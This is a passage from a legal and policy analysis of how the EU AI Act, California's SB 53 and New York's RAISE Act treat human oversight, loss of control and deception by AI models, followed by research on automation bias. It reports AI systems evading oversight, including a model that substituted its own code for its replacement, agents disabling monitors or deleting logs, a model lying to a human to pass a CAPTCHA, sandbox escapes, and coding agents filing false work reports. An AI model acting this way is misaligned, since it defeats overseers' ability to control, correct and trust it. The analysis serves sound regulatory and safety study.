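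### Human oversight under Article 14

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whatever role a human reviewer has in the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 14, which requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. An agent that sends rejection letters by itself should therefore have stronger safeguards than one that drafts them for a recruiter.

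The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

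Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The Commission worried about this problem in 1992, though the GDPR's text leaves it out. Under Article 14, the provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, especially when a system gives recommendations. This is a modest requirement, because a provider could put a warning on the recruiter's screen and run a training session without having to show that recruiters catch more errors as a result.

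Awareness also does little to help a recruiter who gets a false reason from a deceptive system and has nothing to check it against. The duty to let overseers monitor for anomalies is more promising, because a provider could meet it by regularly showing overseers the original applications alongside the system's reasons.

### AI agents without a single purpose

A credit-scoring program's provider can describe its purpose in a sentence, but a general-purpose agent may book flights and also read job applications. For such products, the European Commission's draft guidelines consider how the provider presents them. An agent is high-risk if its provider advertises it as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the guidelines then treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly if the uses are feasible and foreseeable given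 the agent's capabilities.

A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by prohibiting recruitment in its terms of service if its website shows the agent comparing CVs. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that widely marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and suggests that it may be a hard standard for providers to meet, since many of them advertise uses in recruitment and public administration.

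The rule prevents a company from profiting from a use while disclaiming it in small print. It could also be too broad, because an agent that 99% of customers use to organise their calendars would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems if its provider failed to exclude other uses clearly. A provider can avoid this by limiting the agent's use consistently, ideally with technical blocks as well as written terms. The draft does not specify how effective those blocks would have to be.

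If the provider excludes recruitment and an employer uses the agent for it anyway, Article 25 may transfer the provider's duties to the employer. The transfer happens when someone modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The rule makes sense for an employer that deliberately turns an office agent into a recruitment tool, but a small firm may not expect to take on an AI developer's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these responsibilities pass between companies.

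Agents that choose their own methods are harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to keep staffing costs below €2 million, and the agent begins to score employees and recommend whom to dismiss. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, but the provider excluded it and the manager never asked for it. One could argue that the employer modified the agent's purpose by giving it a broad instruction and access to personnel files. The employer would answer that it used an office agent for office work. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is little help, because it refers to human behaviour and interaction with other systems and does not mention a system that takes on a new use without being asked.

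*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European policy organisation Interface, offers a different way to sort agents. It points out that agents can pursue loosely specified goals, take complex actions with tools, and adapt when circumstances change. Its proposed scale has five levels, from agents that perform narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that decide and act with minimal human involvement. As autonomy rises, liability for harm would shift from the user to the developer, much as UK law shifts responsibility away from the person in a self-driving car.

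Interface designed the scale for liability, but it also shows what the Act's categories miss. The cost-cutting agent would rank high because it chooses both the task and the method, however its provider describes it. But an equally autonomous agent that plays a video game would also rank high, while a simple program that helps an official assess asylum claims would rank low. The scale would therefore work better as an addition to Annex III than as a replacement for it.

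### Military use and research before release

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Act therefore does not cover a program that recommends targets to an army. If the supplier also sells the program to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the Act can apply to that version.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions keep the Act from burdening a university laboratory that trains a small model and never releases it. They also cover the period in which a developer may first discover that a model deceives its testers.

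The Act is less clear about internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so a company whose agent routinely maintains its European servers has arguably left the development stage, even if no customer can buy the agent. That does not make the agent high-risk, because software maintenance is generally not an Annex III use. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the accompanying Code of Practice addresses loss of control.

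### The postponed rules

Companies do not yet have to follow the rules for high-risk systems because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it handled separately from the proposed changes to the GDPR. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the law took effect on 27 July. The law did not change the definition of an AI system.

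| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system; original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

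One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for compliance. According to the European Parliament's timeline, Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this played a key role in speeding up the Omnibus. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the draft's passages on agents may still change.

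The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. This gives companies certainty, though they may have to comply before all the standards exist. Older systems generally become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell the same design for years. Agents may lose this protection sooner if their developers keep adding new models and tools.

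### The case for a broad definition and a list of uses

The same language model can write a birthday poem and recommend that an official reject an asylum claim. A law that defined danger only by the model's properties would treat both uses alike. Because the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, it can impose duties on the asylum system without applying them to poem writing. The Act's broad definition of an AI system also keeps companies from avoiding these duties by switching technology. An employer that replaces a neural network with an expert system still has a high-risk recruitment tool.

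This combination follows much of Schuett's advice to define scope by technical approach and application together. It is also fairly practical, because a provider knows what it is selling and for what purpose, and a regulator can read the provider's brochures and documentation without examining the model's internals. The definition's coverage of spam filters matters little if their providers have no obligations as a result.

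Critics can say that a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. The power to add uses partly answers this, but it is limited to the eight areas. A more basic problem is that some dangers do not come from the use at all. If a delivery company's scheduling agent copies itself to another firm's servers, the harm comes from its behaviour and its access to computers, and nobody would have expected it from the agent's intended purpose. Intended purpose is a good guide to where an ordinary error would hurt someone, but not to what a misaligned agent might do.

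### Objectives, deception and the stop button

Article 3(1) mentions objectives but effectively leaves out goal-directedness, which puts the definition on the fourth step of the scale. A system needs some objective to qualify, but it can qualify whether it classifies emails or plans for days. The autonomy threshold is too low to serve as a proxy for loss of control, since nearly every system that infers also counts as autonomous. If autonomy did serve as that proxy, the definition would be on the second step.

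Article 5 of the Act does ban AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably not cover the shopping agent that hides the offer at $425, because a $25 loss is hardly significant. For other deception, the Act relies on the third step, duties that might reveal it. Providers of high-risk systems must tell customers about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to certain risks, and must enable overseers to notice anomalies.

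The Act also addresses oversight evasion at the third step, and only for high-risk systems. These must be able to record events automatically, and their overseers must be able to stop them. If a recruitment agent kept running after an overseer pressed its stop button, its provider would be in breach of Article 14. The Act's cybersecurity rules cover tampering by "unauthorised third parties" but do not mention a system that alters its own records. Evasion counts as a "serious incident" only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The log-deleting agent meets every element of Article 3(1), but the Act does not require it to have logs or a stop button unless it has a listed use.

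## Laws that name loss of control and deception by AI models

A newer group of rules applies to the models that power AI agents and refers to some of the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains those obligations in detail. All three laws use computing power as the main test for which models they cover. Loss of control and deception appear in the definitions of what developers must assess and report.

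### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

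- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Because the second item compares the model with a human, courts don't have to decide whether a model can commit a crime. But a person who moves money by mistake is not a thief, so if an agent emptied a bank's accounts, a court would still need some way to tell theft from a bookkeeping error.

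SB 53 is on the first step of the scale for oversight evasion because its third item names the property directly. That item also applies when people are supervising the model. If engineers supervise an agent around the clock and it still copies itself to outside servers and shuts down a power grid, their supervision might exclude the attack from the second item, but the agent has clearly evaded their control.

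Legislators had some evidence for this clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA and told them it was a human with poor eyesight. In another test, a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was meant to go. The committee acknowledged that these were research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger.

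The definition has exceptions, including for information that is publicly available elsewhere and for lawful activity of the federal government. If the military lawfully uses a frontier model to plan strikes, the definition does not cover the resulting deaths, regardless of their number.

### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is something a developer must look for in advance. A critical safety incident is an event that has happened, and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

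1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place.

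Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm to anyone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited some of the other kinds to incidents that result in harm.

The deception clause requires materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. This exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately try to make models deceive them, and a duty to report every success would fall most heavily on the developers that test most.

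The exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests meant to elicit deception. If a developer tests how well a model can hack, and the model hides its activity from the developer's monitors, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the developer did not design the test to elicit deception. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording doesn't go that far.

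The clause also covers only deception of the developer, although the definition of catastrophic risk mentions both developers and users. If a bank runs an agent on another company's frontier model and the agent falsifies its reports to the bank's compliance staff, the bank can lose control of the agent. The clause would not apply, because the model has not deceived its developer.

### New York's RAISE Act

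Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident that are almost identical to California's, with the same thresholds and the same limits on the deception clause.

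An earlier draft from the New York State Senate had a much broader test. It defined "safety incident" to include any case in which a model acted by itself "other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This test did not require evidence that the model had deceived anyone. But agents routinely do things their users did not specifically request, such as installing a missing software library, so developers would have had to check many harmless actions for evidence of risk.

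That draft also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly independent audits, but the final act does neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the act also leaves out whistleblower protections, which California kept for employees who manage these risks.

New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the act, a general power that California did not give its agencies.

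### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

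The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Other criteria it may consider include benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to a California expert report quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds miss.

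The Act's articles barely describe what a dangerous model might do. A recital mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent, and the details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

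Developers that follow that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

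An appendix lists features of a model that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Some are capabilities, such as planning over long periods and evading human oversight. Others are propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. These include:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive
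- pursuing goals, seeking power, or harmfully resisting changes to its goals
- colluding with other AI systems

Separating capabilities from propensities is useful because a model may be able to write a convincing false report but never do so unprompted, while a weaker model may try often and fail. SB 53's framework rules refer mainly to capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply without saying much about what its model tends to do.

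The Code is the only text in this group that names goal-directedness, deception and oversight evasion, and it is the least binding. A developer that rejects the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act, but can argue for a different list of risks.

### What the definitions trigger

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework on catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. New York imposes nearly the same duties. In the EU, signatories of the Code write a similar framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market.

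| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumption above 10²⁵; designation possible below |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Faster warning | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None specific to imminent harm |
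| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these texts bans deceptive models. A Californian developer could find that its model deceives its monitors, publish an accurate summary of that finding, and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to proceed only if they consider the systemic risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw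 a model.

None of these laws requires a licence either. New York comes closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing.

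The two state laws also give people harmed by a model no right to compensation or an explanation. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue, and only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Colorado will entitle rental applicants to an explanation when software rejects them, but someone injured in California by a model that its developer has lost control of has to rely on ordinary liability law. Members of the public can report an incident to California, but the state does not have to review their reports.

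### Who decides that a model deceived

Under SB 53, the developer decides, at least at first, whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. The law does not define "deceptive techniques", and the developer has the logs and knows what its monitors were supposed to catch. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers submit, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a company that submits none.

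Suppose the log-deleting agent runs on a frontier model. Deleting entries that would reveal a forbidden change looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, and it subverts monitoring. But the developer might say that the agent was only freeing up disk space. Researchers could test that explanation by checking whether the agent also deletes harmless entries, or whether it stops deleting entries about the change when the change is permitted. The statute leaves open whether "to subvert" requires such evidence of purpose or only that the deletion had this effect. Whether anyone can measure deception reliably is a separate problem.

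The developer would then have to decide whether the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Reformatting some code against instructions probably would not show this, but the developer would find it much harder to deny if the agent had weakened the security around the model's weights. A company can honestly reach the answer it prefers in the wide range of cases between these two.

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This capability is worrying, but SB 53's deception clause applies only if a model actually uses deceptive techniques, and an agent that openly switches off a monitor may not have deceived anyone.

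California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer has no duty to report deception it hasn't detected. The state's ban on misleading statements doesn't help either, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a deceived developer can truthfully say that it found no deception. New York's deadline can also start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This rule is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving a suspicious gap in its logs unexplained.

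### What counts as evading control

SB 53 does not define "evading" either. Some cases are clear, such as a model that copies its weights to a server its developer cannot reach. Others depend on whose control matters. If a criminal persuades a model to ignore its developer's safety rules, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control while doing what its user wanted. If the model refuses the criminal's request, it has literally evaded the user's control, though a court would almost certainly not treat a refusal as the danger the legislature meant.

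An accident is harder to classify. A network fault could prevent a stop command from reaching an agent, which then keeps trading and loses its user's money. "Evading" suggests that the agent did something to avoid control. "Loss of control", the phrase in the list of incidents, covers the fault more naturally because it describes the developer's situation, whatever the agent was trying to do. The legislature used the phrases in different places without explaining how they relate.

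The vagueness matters less in the definition of catastrophic risk than it would in a scope test. Developers can plan for a model that escapes and causes a billion dollars in damage without knowing exactly where evasion begins. The high threshold also excludes most trivial cases, such as a shopping agent that splits an order to avoid a manager's approval. The vagueness matters more when a developer must decide within days whether to report an event.

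### Small incidents and smaller models

The thresholds also exclude some serious incidents. Suppose an agent openly ignores a stop command and wipes the billing records of several hospitals, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries. Control has clearly failed, but the event is not a critical safety incident, because the third kind requires death or injury and the fourth requires deception. The developer would have had to report it if it had caused even one nonfatal injury.

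The damage must also come from a single incident. If a model escaped and caused $600 million in damage at one company in March and another $600 million elsewhere in May, the developer might argue that these were two incidents, each below the billion-dollar threshold. The state could reply that they were one incident because both followed from the same escape.

American and European rules differ on self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. In California and New York, developers must report it under the first category only if someone is hurt, though it may still count under the fourth if the model deceived its developer. The EU's Code lists it among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days.

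A high reporting threshold can keep trivial reports from hiding important ones. Developers run enormous numbers of agents, many of which break minor rules, and a small state office could not read a report on each violation. But regulators in other fields collect information about near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from alone, and a model that evades control without hurting anyone is the equivalent of a near miss. California could ask developers to include counts and short descriptions of such events in the confidential summaries they already send every three months. This would take little effort, and nobody would have to decide whether each event was potentially catastrophic.

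Computing thresholds exclude other cases. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations can deceive its developer without triggering any duty, although SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones and that a focus on size could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same computing threshold, although the legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller models may need legislation later.

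Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and concealed an incident would break the law but would not face the fines it sets. California might still pursue the start-up under more general statutes.

### Enforcement and incident reports so far

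Outsiders do not know how many incidents developers have reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. A very low total in California could mean that incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of them, or that developers are not reporting them.

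In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety promises when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

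California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, relying on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These old, general rules do not depend on computing power or on how a model behaved. They can cover conduct that SB 53's incident definition may miss, but only after something has gone wrong.

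### Attempts to override state law

The federal government may prevent the state definitions from being tested. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a national policy framework released in 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws, including those that regulate AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets.

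An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Congress does not seem to have passed a statute overriding either act by early December 2026. The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law, in Colorado, relied on equal protection. That argument would fit SB 53 poorly, because SB 53 does not address discrimination between groups. A challenge to it would more likely claim that the state is regulating business beyond its borders or forcing companies to speak.

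Supporters of a federal override reasonably object to having fifty different definitions of the same danger. So far, however, New York has largely copied California's definitions, although the two laws differ on matters such as deadlines, penalties, whistleblower protections and the power to write further rules. Both states let their agencies accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict, so Congress could create a single reporting system without cancelling the state laws.

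SB 53 already yields to contracts between federal bodies and developers where the two strictly conflict. The Pentagon could use such a contract to keep information about a model secret, so California officials might never learn of an incident involving that model.

States may go further. A bill in the New York State Senate would have the new office issue safety regulations and review them every year, taking into account any critical safety incidents.

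### The case for naming behaviour, and the problem of self-assessment

A rule that names deception covers the log-deleting agent's behaviour whatever the agent's job is, while rules based on a system's use or on the absence of a human do not. Such a rule also gives an engineer who notices missing log entries grounds to tell a manager that the event may be reportable. In California, if an employee responsible for addressing such risks has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law and tells the attorney general, the company may not retaliate.

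Naming catastrophic risk in law also gives a company's promises legal force. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company paused some internal work on the model. If a large developer's published framework promises a pause at such a threshold, continuing the work violates SB 53, whereas before 2026 it would mainly have damaged the company's reputation.

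Critics can answer that under SB 53 the developer controls nearly every step. It chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and decides whether an incident is reportable. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. SB 53 does not prevent such changes if the companies disclose them.

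Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had good reasons for omitting some, and SB 53 would not have required it to publish any of the incidents. Still, the state learned the larger number by investigating, which suggests that a regulator who waits for companies to report incidents will learn about only some of them.

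Some self-assessment is unavoidable, because only the developer sees a model's behaviour during development. Financial accounting has a similar problem, since a company's own staff keep its books, and the usual solution is an outside auditor with access to the records. California's legislators removed a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030, and New York's final act does not require them. The EU's Code does require independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

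This omission is a bigger weakness than the vague wording. An auditor who could compare a sample of logs with the company's reporting decisions would soon find out whether the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" was excluding serious cases. A more precise definition would achieve much less if only the developer applied it.

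## Whether a human reviewer lowers the risk from a misleading system

Outside auditors are rare, so employees or officers do most of the human checking that the law relies on, by reviewing a system's output before anyone acts on it. If the reviewer has a meaningful part in a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules on automated decision-making technology do not apply to it. A weapon usually does not need the Pentagon's senior review if its operator selects the targets. All of these exemptions are based on the assumption that human involvement makes the decision safer.

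Critics doubt that a human reviewer lowers the risk from a misleading system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed the research on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them. Green also argued that such policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for an algorithm's mistakes. The critics' case has grown stronger since, because many systems now also write the summary or report that the reviewer reads.

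### Three ways a review can fail

Suppose a recruiter approves hiring software's mistaken rejection of an applicant. She may have misunderstood the output, for instance by reading a score of 70 as a 70% chance of success when it was a ranking. She may have understood it but not checked it against the application. Or she may have checked carefully and been misled, because the software gave a false reason or left the applicant's best job out of its summary.

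Each failure needs a different remedy. Training can help a recruiter who misreads scores, and more time can help one who doesn't open the files. But if the system misleads a recruiter and everything she looks at comes from it, neither helps much, and she needs information from another source.

### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how advice changes people's minds in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time, and more often if the instructions said the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, though they had no other evidence of this.

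Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. When the AI was wrong on the easier trials, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, against 18% for the civilians. These estimates account for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI.

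This is encouraging evidence for military training, but it isn't conclusive. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the survey in 2025 rather than 2022. The experiment also used only ten pictures, so it provides little evidence about an officer who has to approve 80 suggested targets in an hour.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the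 figures were 82% and 46%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts changed a correct judgment to match wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake thanks to the AI in 29. The 7% isn't comparable with the much higher mammography figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

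### Overriding the wrong recommendations

A reviewer can also disagree with a system often and still accept its worst recommendations, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found when it tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone. Others received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

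The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. The discriminatory AI still changed whom they picked. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, but those using the discriminatory AI disadvantaged women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

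EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In interviews for the study it summarises, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The summary recommends training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of results.

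*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger shift in a US hiring experiment. The 528 participants chose three of five applicants to interview for various jobs. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI or with neutral recommendations. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

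The participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters, and they had only four minutes per job. But even with more time, reviewing each choice separately would not reveal the bias, because the four applicants were equally qualified and a recruiter could defend choosing any of them. The bias would show only when her choices were added up across jobs, so New York City's bias audits are better suited to finding it than any review of individual files.

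University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop do not address how biased recommendations affect the reviewer.

### When the system supplies the evidence

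A reviewer who looks for evidence may find only what the system has selected. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with 46 physicians who answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could revise their own.

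The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, those who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but the gap is large, and the second group had examined the evidence and found it convincing.

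Reports by AI agents create a similar difficulty. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unfaithful claim in 37% of them. In the tests described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. An employer who asks an agent to read 200 job applications therefore can't rely on its statement that it has read them all.

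*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers later tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

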